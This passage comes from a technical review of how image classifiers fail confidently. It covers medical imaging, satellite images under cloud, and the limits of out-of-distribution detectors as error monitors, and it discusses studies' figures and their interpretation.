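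AURC alone cannot narrow the split further, but the ranking was not perfect. Bungert and colleagues' conference poster shows two benign lesions of the unseen types that the network classified as malignant with a confidence of 1.00. A stricter threshold would have removed nearly every other case before these two. In the clinic, both faults require training the network on the missing lesion types or keeping those lesions away from it, because changing the threshold alone is not enough.

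### Three places where silent failures lie

SF-Visuals compresses the network's features for each image to 50 numbers, and then to three coordinates with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighboring points together. It plots each image as a dot that a researcher can click to see the picture. The tool also divides each class into nine clusters and shows the image nearest each cluster's center, which gives an impression of what is typical of the class as the network represents it.

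For the skin lesions from Memorial Sloan Kettering, with ConfidNet as the score, silent failures appeared in three places.

Most of the confident errors were at the edge of a cluster, near the boundary between benign and malignant. Images there are ambiguous and should get low confidence scores, so Bungert and colleagues interpret the high scores as a sign of general overconfidence in this area. Close by was a layer of errors with low scores, which an abstention rule would catch. Next came a layer of correct answers with low scores, which a clinic would refer unnecessarily.

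Other silent failures lay deep inside the wrong class's cluster. The network had treated malignant lesions as ordinary benign ones, or the reverse. Because these cases were not ambiguous to the network, there was no reason to expect low output scores.

The remaining silent failures were outliers, far from the main clusters. A distance score could flag these, along with any distant-but-easy cases.

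These locations come from one score on one clinic's images. Because t-SNE can distort distances, a dot's position does not measure how far the image lies from the training data. Still, the picture helps explain why no score was best everywhere. A score that corrects overconfidence near the boundary may not detect outliers, and one that detects outliers cannot flag errors in the middle of a cluster.

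### Malignant lesions that look benign

Some malignant lesions from Memorial Sloan Kettering were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant training lesions. They resembled the benign training lesions in these respects, and the viewer placed them deep in the benign cluster. The network classified one of them as benign, and ConfidNet assigned that prediction a confidence score of 1.0.

A distance rule would make the same mistake. *TrustScore*, one of the scores Bernhardt and colleagues tested, divides the distance to the nearest training example outside the predicted class by the distance to the nearest one inside it. Suppose a malignant lesion lies 1 unit from the nearest benign training lesion and 6 units from the nearest malignant one. If the network classifies it as benign, its TrustScore is 6, the same as for a typical benign mole at those distances. Suppose also that an odd-looking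 but harmless mole lies 10 units from the nearest benign lesion and 13 from the nearest malignant one. The network classifies it correctly, but its TrustScore is only 1.3. With a threshold of 2, the clinic would accept the benign classification of the cancer and refer the harmless mole.

In Bernhardt and colleagues' tests, TrustScore did well on some datasets but much worse than softmax on kidney cells and on X-rays for pneumonia. The classes in these two datasets overlapped more in plots of the features. When examples of both classes lie close together, the nearest neighbor is weak evidence of the correct class.

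Bungert and colleagues saw similar errors without any shift. One familiar malignant lesion lay deep in the benign cluster, and they suggest that it either belonged to a rare subtype or had the wrong label. More training examples might fix the error if the subtype was rare, but if the label was wrong, the network may have been right. On the lung scans, the malignant nodules were typically small, bright and round, and the network confidently misread a malignant one that was larger, darker and less compact. Labels are a concern here too, because they come from four people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. A nodule counts as malignant if its average rating is above 2, so ratings of 2, 2, 2 and 3 are enough.

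Brightening an image could also create this resemblance. It made the skin around one malignant lesion look smoother and reduced the contrast between a lung nodule and its background. In both cases, the network's prediction for the original image was uncertain, and it misclassified the brightened image as benign.

A chest X-ray study offers a possible mechanism for such errors. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system. They examined confident answers about pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, using Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image areas that contributed to a prediction. In one network, the heatmap centered on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident correct detections and in all eight confident false alarms.

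Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the collapsed lungs in CheXpert resulted from inserting a catheter on the right side, which would have led the network to rely on location instead of visible signs of collapse. A second network, whose heatmaps were more spread out, made only four such false alarms. The numbers are small and the team calls the evidence suggestive, but a network that relied on a fixed location would give false alarms the same high confidence as correct detections.

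### One score at two hospitals

DeVries and Taylor's method outperformed every other score when the held-out data came from Memorial Sloan Kettering, but did poorly when it came from Barcelona. Other scores were just as inconsistent. On chest X-rays, MC dropout helped when the images were brightened and did harm when they were darkened, at every strength.

Bungert and colleagues suggest that protecting a model against one change makes it more vulnerable to another. The results could also have simpler explanations. The two tests used different models, because holding out one clinic left the other in the training data. AURC on the skin images from new clinics averaged only about 0.8% with softmax, which is so low that a handful of confident errors can decide which score ranks first. The clinics may also have produced different kinds of error, with more outliers at one and more boundary cases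 at the other.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined a reversal of this kind in detail. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on new images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. The score they examined measures how strongly the heatmap for a finding concentrates on the chest rather than, say, the edge of the image. It seems sensible to trust a finding more when the network relied on the chest.

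For one of the networks, this score was useless at NIH, with an error AUROC of 0.484 among the findings the network reported, but somewhat informative in Hanoi, at 0.618. The team combined the score with the network's confidence, using weights fitted at NIH. With those weights, a heatmap concentrated on the chest counted slightly against a finding. In Hanoi it should have counted in favor, and including the score lowered error AUROC there by 0.023.

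Within single findings, the score was close to chance at both sites, so Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of cases. Suppose, for example, every report of an enlarged heart gets a score of 1.8 and every report of a lung lesion gets 1.5.

| Reported finding | Score | Right at home | Wrong at home | Right abroad | Wrong abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 1.8 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
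| Lung lesion | 1.5 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

The score does not distinguish correct predictions from errors within either finding. But when the two findings are pooled, its error AUROC is 0.40 at home and 0.65 abroad, because the higher-scoring finding is the less reliable one at home and the more reliable one abroad. A developer who sees only the pooled figures might conclude that the score works abroad.

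Differences in labels and imaging technique probably contributed too. The NIH labels come from written reports, so some apparent false alarms there may be real findings missing from the labels. For the Hanoi images, five radiologists agreed on the labels. Those images also all come from one view of the chest, while the NIH set includes two.

The network's own confidence, measured by how far its output lay above the threshold for reporting a finding, was more stable, with an error AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69 at all three sites. Keeping only the more confident half of one network's reports in Hanoi reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%. The reporting thresholds transferred badly. At Stanford the same network found under 1% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at NIH, although its diagnostic AUC for edema was still 0.83. Labelled scans from Stanford could correct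 that threshold.

### Failures grouped by image texture

Researchers can look for groups on which a model performs poorly by comparing image properties, as well as age, sex or hospital. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) groups X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail, which depends on sharpness, noise and processing. The method uses a Fourier transform to split each image into patterns of different fineness, records the average strength at each level, and groups images with similarly shaped profiles. It requires neither diagnoses nor access to the classifier.

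A network trained on CheXpert had a diagnostic AUC of 0.835 for pleural effusion on NIH images, but only 0.645 on the images with unusual texture profiles. Dividing the same images by age, sex or view gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, so none of those divisions would have exposed the problem. The 0.645 comes from pooling leftover groups of fewer than ten images each, and the worst of several groups will look bad partly by chance. But AUC also varied more between the ordinary texture groups than between random groups of the same size and share of disease, in some cases nearly twice as much.

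Distance from the training data was a less consistent guide to the network's errors. Halimi and colleagues tested a detector based on feature distance on three findings, using images from three outside sources for each. In four of the nine tests, the network diagnosed the images flagged as distant better than the test set as a whole. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, AUC on NIH images was 0.888 among flagged images and 0.778 overall. The texture method also flagged images that were easier than average in two of the nine tests.

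Halimi and colleagues suggest that feature distance can miss changes in image quality because training makes networks insensitive to them. But their study measures diagnosis, not abstention, so it does not show whether the network was confident about its errors on the unusual images. If its confidence was low, an ordinary confidence threshold would already catch many of those errors.

### Medical foundation models

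*Foundation models* are large networks that learn general features from many images, often without labels, before being adapted to a particular task. Better features might distinguish a small, round cancer from a benign mole, which would prevent some confident errors. There is still little direct evidence on how well these models' confidence separates their errors from their correct predictions.

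Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, rotated each chest X-ray by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions and added up how far its features moved in RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. They divided about 43,000 test images into four groups of similar size, from the most stable to the least. The table compares the second most stable group with the least stable one when RAD-DINO was also the classifier. For the more stable group, recall and AUC come from a sample with the same share of disease as the least stable group.

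| Finding | Recall, more stable | Recall, least stable | Mean confidence, more stable | Mean confidence, least stable | AUC, more stable | AUC, least stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 78% | 56% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Edema | 84% | 68% | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Collapsed lung | 81% | 54% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Pleural effusion | 83% | 61% | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

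In the least stable group, the model missed the most disease but was the most confident on average. Two other networks showed the same pattern, although RAD-DINO had a higher diagnostic AUC than both. Shu and colleagues conclude that conventional confidence scores do not reveal these failures.

The figures support a milder conclusion. Most of the extra confidence was on healthy patients. In the least stable group, mean confidence was 0.92 for patients without an effusion and 0.78 for those with one, the latter slightly lower than in the other groups. Patients in the least stable group were also about eleven years younger on average than those in the most stable group. The model may have predicted "healthy" more readily for younger patients, and usually been right. Diagnostic AUC was highest in the least stable group, so a lower threshold for reporting disease could catch many of the missed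 cases. Showing that confidence fails here would require the confidence scores of the missed patients, but the study reports only averages over all diseased patients.

The study also does not compare how well rotation and softmax rank individual errors. That comparison matters because elaborate scores still rarely outperform simple ones at detecting errors, according to a survey of earlier work in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026).

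Mardhani's failure on the DDR retinal images is clearer evidence that confident errors persist, because that classifier used features from a foundation model, RETFound. Its output layer, however, was trained on a single collection. A foundation model can also be used to check another model's answers, as *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) does for organ outlines on MRI scans. Such a check still measures distance, so a cancer whose features match those of benign lesions would also pass.

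## Satellite images under cloud: features that do not register the change

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images more directly. They added simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise to satellite and aerial images, and examined the confidence of classifiers built on 16 image encoders, the parts of a network that turn images into features. As cloud cover grew, accuracy fell sharply but confidence fell much less, and abstaining on the images with the lowest confidence hardly helped. The researchers suspect that the features of satellite-trained encoders change too little under cloud to lower the classifier's confidence.

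### Sixteen encoders under one kind of classifier

Eight of the encoders learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs. The last is a baseline with untrained filters. Lehmann and colleagues froze every encoder and trained a *linear probe* on its features, using only clean images. The probe multiplies the features by a table of weights, adds offsets to get one logit per class, and applies softmax.

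| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE (aerial scenes) | 10 | 3,660 | 1,015 |
| m-EuroSAT (land use) | 10 | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| RESISC45 (aerial and satellite scenes) | 45 | 24,800 | 6,300 |
| So2Sat (types of built-up and natural land) | 17 | 20,578 | 986 |

Each corruption has five levels of severity. Clouds and their shadows cover about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and nearly the whole image at severity 5. Motion blur averages each pixel with its horizontal neighbours, over a width of 3 pixels at severity 1 and 21 at severity 5. The team tuned the opacity of the clouds to each dataset, so severity 3 does not represent the same physical condition in every dataset.

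The next table gives accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among images with similar confidence. All figures are averages over the four datasets.

| Encoder | Accuracy, clean | Calibration error, clean | Cloud severity 3 | Cloud severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-trained, mean of 8 | 84.7% | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs, mean of 7 | 83.9% | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
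| TerraMind (satellite) | 86.9% | 0.027 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Panopticon (satellite) | 88.1% | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Swin-Tiny (ordinary photographs) | 83.5% | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Untrained filters | 73.9% | 0.039 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Results on clean images did not predict these differences. Swin-Tiny had the worst calibration of all 16 encoders on clean images and the best at cloud severity 3. The satellite-trained group had the larger average calibration error at every severity of all three corruptions, almost always from overconfidence.

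### Dropping the least confident tenth

Lehmann and colleagues measured abstention by excess AURC and by the gain in accuracy from dropping the least confident 10% of images. Excess AURC rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5. The accuracy gain shrank towards zero as severity rose, and fell slightly below zero for the untrained filters under cloud and for three satellite-trained encoders (OlmoEarth-base, TerraMind and DOFA) under sensor noise. A negative gain means the classifier was right more often on the images it dropped than on those it kept.

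They conclude that abstention based on confidence cannot avoid confident errors. But some of the lost gain follows from lower accuracy alone. If accuracy is a and at least a tenth of the answers are wrong, abstaining on a tenth of the cases can raise accuracy only to a ÷ 0.9, a gain of a ÷ 9, even with a perfect ranking. Excess AURC also depends on accuracy. For a random ranking it is −a ln a, which peaks when accuracy is about 37% and falls to zero as accuracy approaches zero.

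| Images | Mean accuracy | Largest possible gain from dropping 10% | Excess AURC, measured | Excess AURC, random ranking | Measured ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.148 | 0.355 | 42% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

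The last column shows that the ranking deteriorated, and continued to do so between cloud severities 3 and 5, where excess AURC barely moved. It was still better than random on average. The random values assume that every encoder had the mean accuracy on every dataset. Accounting for the actual variation in accuracy would lower them and put the measured rankings somewhat closer to random. Under sensor noise, excess AURC fell beyond severity 2. Lehmann and colleagues attribute this to accuracy approaching chance, where no ranking can reduce risk by much.

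At cloud severity 5, a person would see at once that cloud hid the ground. Accuracy was 0.15, so even a user with a perfect ranking would have to set aside 85% of the images to remove every error. Calibration error averaged about 0.50 across the 16 encoders, nearly all of it overconfidence, so mean confidence was still around 0.65. An abstention rule with a threshold chosen on clean images would therefore probably set aside far fewer than 85%.

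### How confidence might survive the cloud

Lehmann and colleagues propose that these confident errors arise because a satellite-trained encoder produces similar features for cloudy and clear images of the same scene. The probe receives only the features, so its logits stay about as far apart as they were for the clear image, and softmax still gives one class a high probability. But under cloud, the features lose details that identify the scene, so the confident answer is often wrong. In the ReLU theorem, by contrast, confidence rises because the logits grow without limit.

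To measure this *rigidity*, the team used *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way to compare networks. CKA compares the relationships between images rather than the features of each image directly. Take a few hundred clear images, subtract the average from each feature, and compute the dot product of the features of every pair of images. Call these numbers K(i, j). They are large and positive for images that the encoder treats as similar. Do the same for the cloudy versions to get L(i, j). Then

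CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) ÷ √[Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²]

where the sums run over all pairs. CKA is 1 if the two sets of relationships are the same up to a scaling factor, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The team also measured how far each image's features moved (its *drift*) and correlated drift with confidence. The last row of the table gives the number of images with drift above the encoder's median, confidence above 0.9 and a wrong answer.

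| Measure | Satellite-trained | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between clean and corrupted images | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| CKA at severity 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| CKA at severity 5 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between drift and confidence | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Confident errors with high drift, share of all images | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The correlation between confidence and feature drift was weak in both groups and almost absent in the satellite-trained one. It would have been strongly negative if confidence fell whenever the features moved. Half of all images have above-median drift, so a share of 0.14 means that 28% of those images received a confident wrong answer, compared with 12% for the other group. A user who reviewed only images with confidence below 0.9 would miss all of these errors.

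### What high CKA leaves open

Accuracy falls under cloud, which could not happen if the logits, and so the predicted classes, stayed the same. The features must therefore move enough to change the predicted class, but in a way that still leaves one logit well above the others.

Because CKA subtracts the average from each feature, it does not detect a shift that all images share. Suppose an encoder produces a single feature, with values of 1, 2, 4 and 5 for four images, and the probe classifies values below 3 as forest and values above 3 as town. If cloud adds 4 to every value, the values become 5, 6, 8 and 9. CKA is still exactly 1, even though the features have moved far toward the town side. The probe now classifies all four images as town, each at least as confidently as it classified the clearest town image before.

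CKA can also miss the loss of fine detail. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted directions from a language model's features, starting with those in which the features varied least. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA changed by more than it does between two training runs of the same network. By then a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. This matters especially for the satellite-trained encoders, because a few directions account for most of their variation. Their estimated effective number of directions was about 13, compared with 31 for the other encoders. Cloud could erase small differences between classes while the few dominant directions kept CKA high.

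Accuracy can also drop when the features still contain the information. In *RSPDBench*, Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026) degraded satellite images in several ways and retrained the probe on the degraded versions. On one dataset, retraining recovered about 75% of the performance lost to noise, so the features still contained much of the information and the original probe had failed to use it. With reduced resolution, the score after retraining was still about 20% lower than on clean images. The benchmark did not include cloud.

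Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, found that features can contain information about cloud even when the classifier hasn't been trained to use it. They froze encoders trained on aerial photographs of France and added a small network that predicts the size of the classifier's error. They then tested it on real satellite images from a dataset whose makers had discarded some images because of cloud, shadow or snow. The network gave higher uncertainty to the discarded images than to the ones kept, but a version trained on ordinary photographs did not. These encoders differ from those of Lehmann and colleagues, so the two results do not conflict, but this result makes it less likely that training on images of the Earth necessarily produces features that ignore cloud.

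### Whether satellite training is to blame

Lehmann and colleagues present rigidity as a hypothesis, based on correlations across encoders from a single run. For each combination of corruption and severity, they compared CKA with the increase in calibration error across 15 encoders. All 15 correlations were positive, with a median of 0.39, and six were statistically significant. The same encoders appear in every comparison, so these results provide weaker support than 15 separate experiments would.

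Panopticon is a clear exception. It was rigid, with a CKA of 0.79, but only 3% of its answers were confident errors with high drift, the lowest share of any encoder. Swin-Tiny had a lower calibration error under cloud, however. Panopticon's designers trained it to accept images from any sensor, which may have helped, but one encoder is too few to tell. The untrained filters also fit the hypothesis poorly, because they were the most overconfident of all under cloud although they had learned nothing from satellite images. Lehmann and colleagues left them out of the CKA analysis because they have only two layers.

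The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training method. Models trained on ordinary photographs are often shown blurred and recoloured versions, while many satellite models are trained mainly on cropped, flipped or partly masked images. Training on blurred images could explain some of the advantage under blur. Two other explanations are less convincing. Many satellite collections exclude cloudy images, but the gap also appeared under blur and noise. Some encoders used extra wavelengths, but on the two datasets where all encoders received only ordinary colour images, the gap at cloud severity 3 was slightly larger (0.44 against 0.25).

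It is also unclear how much of this applies to real changes in the data. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight satellite foundation models on new places, periods and sensors. Performance fell by around 20%, far less than under heavy simulated cloud, and the satellite models were about as robust as general ones. Fine-tuning the whole encoder instead of freezing it made little difference to this drop. The benchmark does not measure confidence, so a fine-tuned encoder might still be less overconfident than a frozen one.

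### Temperature scaling, ensembles and a Gaussian process

Lehmann and colleagues tried three repairs. One was temperature scaling, for which they chose the temperature on 400 clean images, as a user without cloudy examples would have to. At cloud severity 3, calibration error rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite-trained group and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the other group. The scaling didn't help because a temperature fitted to clean images contains no information about cloud. Lehmann and colleagues note that Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) had found the same failure in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an early large comparison of uncertainty methods.

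An ensemble of five probes did a little better. At severity 3, it lowered the satellite-trained group's error by about 0.04 on average and the other group's by less than 0.01. The effect varied widely between encoders. For OlmoEarth-base at severity 5, it cut the error of 0.62 by 0.18, while for Prithvi, another satellite model, it raised the error by 0.03. All five probes use the same frozen features, which limits how much their predictions can differ when those features are misleading. The user also has to train and run five probes instead of one.

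Replacing the linear probe with a Gaussian process gave the largest improvement, roughly halving calibration error under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. On clean images, however, the Gaussian process's calibration error was about 0.108, three times the linear probe's 0.036. It was also slower to train and harder to fit. The team's original version was unstable on several encoders, and they had to simplify how it measures similarity between images.

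A Gaussian process on frozen features cannot respond to a change that the features leave out. The extreme case is *feature collapse*, in which a network maps familiar and unfamiliar images to the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that the Gaussian process is then confident about both. The improvement under cloud is therefore further evidence that the features reflected some of the change. Lehmann and colleagues judged all three repairs by the quality of the probabilities, so their results don't show whether any of the repairs ranked the errors lower in confidence.

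### Abstaining on other signals

Since confidence failed, Lehmann and colleagues recommend looking for signs of change in the features themselves. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) do this in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, using a classifier to detect from a network's internal activations whether an image comes from a new source. This identifies unfamiliar images but doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

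*SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) bases its abstention rule on three kinds of signal. The first covers the place's elevation, slope and land cover, and how many of the encoder's training images came from nearby. The second is the distance from the image's features to 64 typical points in the training data. The third comes from an ensemble and measures how unsure its members are and how much they disagree. A small decision tree, at most three questions deep, combines the signals. The team trained the tree on cases where they knew whether the model had failed.

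They tested the rule on maps of burn scars, floods and landslides, all made from the features of one satellite-trained encoder. A map counted as a failure if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was below 0.6 (0.5 for landslides). The table gives AURC.

| Abstention score | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (the failure rate) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Ensemble disagreement, without a tree | 0.240 | 0.159 | 0.491 |
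| Tree with all signals | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.392 |
| Tree with ensemble signals only | 0.138 | 0.104 | 0.412 |
| Tree with feature distance only | 0.198 | 0.210 | 0.494 |
| Tree with place only | 0.351 | 0.205 | 0.604 |

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues emphasize that the full rule beats each single signal, but only the full rule used a tree in that comparison. A tree limited to the ensemble signals did better than the full rule on burn scars and floods. On landslides, the full rule's lead was smaller than the variation between training runs, and the test set had only 68 images. Feature distance was no better than chance on floods, and the description of the place was worse than chance on burn scars and landslides. Much of the improvement over raw disagreement therefore seems to come from learning what past failures looked like.

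The improvement on floods also depends on coverage, the share of images for which the model gives an answer. At 50% coverage, 10.7% of the accepted maps were failures under the full rule and 10.8% under disagreement alone. At 75% coverage, disagreement alone was slightly better. Most of the difference in AURC must therefore come from lower coverages. A flood agency is unlikely to use these because it needs maps of the whole affected area.

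The ensemble signals worked better here than confidence did in the cloud experiment, but the conditions were easier. The team had filtered the flood images by cloud cover and did not test the rule under cloud. A tree trained on failures under clear skies could have the same weakness as a temperature chosen on clean images, because its training data would include no failures under cloud.

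## Detectors of unfamiliar images: rejecting right answers and passing wrong ones

A detector of changed features, like the kind Lehmann and colleagues recommend, could recognize every unfamiliar image and still predict errors poorly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every image from outside the training distribution and accepted every image from inside it. It accepted all the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images, and it rejected many correct answers when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of ordinary ones.

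### Two boundaries that do not coincide

Guérin and colleagues define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs it classifies correctly. Unlike the training distribution, the scope depends on the model as well as the data, so two networks trained on the same photographs have different scopes. Much research on safety monitors uses the training distribution as a stand-in for the scope, on the assumption that a network does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others.

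This assumption can fail in two ways. A detector of unfamiliar inputs rejects easy cases that lie outside the distribution but inside the scope, such as most of the severe retinal cases. It also accepts inputs that lie inside the distribution but outside the scope, because they look ordinary even though the model gets them wrong.

The training distribution also has no exact boundary under covariate shift. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that even ordinary test images almost never lie geometrically between the training images, so only the training images themselves are indisputably inside the distribution. Errors are much easier to define because anyone with labelled images can count them.

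### A thousand photographs of each kind

One network in the study classified 93.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when the experimenters doubled the brightness, to 55.2% when they tripled it and to 37.9% when they quadrupled it.

Suppose a perfect detector of unfamiliar images receives 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 with doubled brightness, and rejects all the brightened ones as unfamiliar. The network was right about 804 of the rejected images and wrong about the other 196. The detector accepts all the ordinary photographs, including 63 that the network got wrong.

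The table shows the same calculation for the other brightness levels and for 1,000 images of classes the network never learned. Precision is the share of rejected images that were errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the detector rejected.

| Unfamiliar images | Right answers rejected | Errors caught | Errors missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 2 | 804 | 196 | 63 | 20% | 76% |
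| Brightness × 3 | 552 | 448 | 63 | 45% | 88% |
| Brightness × 4 | 379 | 621 | 63 | 62% | 91% |
| New classes | 0 | 1,000 | 63 | 100% | 94% |

At double brightness, the detector reduces the selective risk from 13.0% to 6.3%, but it also halves the coverage. A perfect error detector would reduce the risk to zero and keep coverage at 87%.

By Chow's rule, rejecting a whole group of images lowers the total penalty only if the group's error rate is above c, the penalty for an abstention when the penalty for an error is 1. With c = 0.2, rejecting the images at double brightness adds a penalty of 200 and avoids one of 196, so the total rises by 4. Rejecting those at four times the brightness adds the same 200 but avoids 621.

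New classes remove the first mismatch, because the network has no right answers on them for the detector to reject. The second mismatch remains, because the detector still passes the 63 errors on ordinary photographs. The share of errors it misses depends on the mix of images. If only 100 of the images show new classes, the same perfect detector catches 100 of 163 errors, and its recall drops from 94% to 61%.

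### Fifty-four scenarios and six monitors

Guérin and colleagues ran this test on three image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets came from other collections with different classes, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the ordinary test images, and three were adversarial versions, with small changes designed to make the network fail. They used two network designs, which made 54 scenarios in total.

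For new classes, the perfect detector's precision at catching errors was necessarily 1, but its median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios it missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower for altered and adversarial images. Precision also fell substantially for those images because the networks classified many of them correctly.

No real detector is perfect, so the team also compared six actual monitors:

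- the maximum softmax probability;
- the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of exp z(k) over all the logits;
- each of these two scores again after ReAct, a method that clips unusually large feature values;
- the Mahalanobis distance;
- Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside them.

The monitors ranked differently depending on whether they were scored on catching errors or on catching unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way on unfamiliar images. Scoring the monitors on errors also showed the benefit of ReAct most clearly. A developer who chose a monitor by its ability to recognize unfamiliar images could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

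Whether a monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar images or errors also affects how to build it. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images belong among the examples of normal data if the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliarity, but not if it is meant to detect errors. They also tend to be outliers in feature space, so including them stretches the boxes. Leaving them out raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77 across the 54 scenarios. The gain was small but consistent, and precision stayed about the same, at 0.68.

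### Dogs among the cats

The perfect detector in these tests used the true source of each image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's features and outputs cannot reliably identify that source. A distance score measures whether the features are unusual, and an output score measures whether the classifier's prediction is split between the classes it was trained on, but neither measures whether the image came from a different source.

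A network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) was about 95% accurate on them. This required features that separate animals from vehicles, but none that separate cats from dogs. When the network was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with a detection AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

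To see how much of this problem a better score could solve, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each set of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar features. This classifier had an unfair advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of the images it would have to detect. It still made errors on the harder sets, and Li and colleagues regard these errors as irreducible for any method based on those features. However, the test rules out only linear separation, and a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.

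Even when the features differ, a distance score may give weight to the wrong ones. Suppose images have 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar images differ only in one feature, whose mean is 3 higher. A distance based on that feature alone has a detection AUROC of 0.97, but a distance based on all 100 has an AUROC of about 0.67, because random variation in the other 99 hides most of the difference.

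Li and colleagues found this effect in real networks. When they kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

Output scores fail for different reasons. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the network is uncertain about them even though they are familiar. Output scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar images. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

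With a threshold on the maximum softmax probability set to accept 95% of familiar images, 14 ImageNet models also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images across three sets. Larger models accepted fewer. ResNet-18, the smallest, accepted between 71% and 83%, depending on the set, while the giant version of DINOv2, trained on images from across the internet, accepted between 45% and 56%.

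Failing to detect an unfamiliar example matters less when the model answers it correctly. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted about 95% of the examples from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. Although SNLI is unfamiliar, it poses the same three-way question as the training data, so the model may answer many of the accepted examples correctly.

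The dogs are a more serious problem, because every answer about them is wrong. If the network computes the same features for a dog as for a cat, no score based on those features can reject the dog without also rejecting the cat. This is true even if the score is designed to detect errors rather than unfamiliar images.

### More data and better density models

One of several proposed remedies that Li and colleagues examined is to measure only *epistemic* uncertainty, the part that comes from having too little data to determine the model's weights. This uncertainty vanishes with unlimited training data, but unfamiliar images still exist. In a test with a Bayesian output layer, detection got worse as training data increased.

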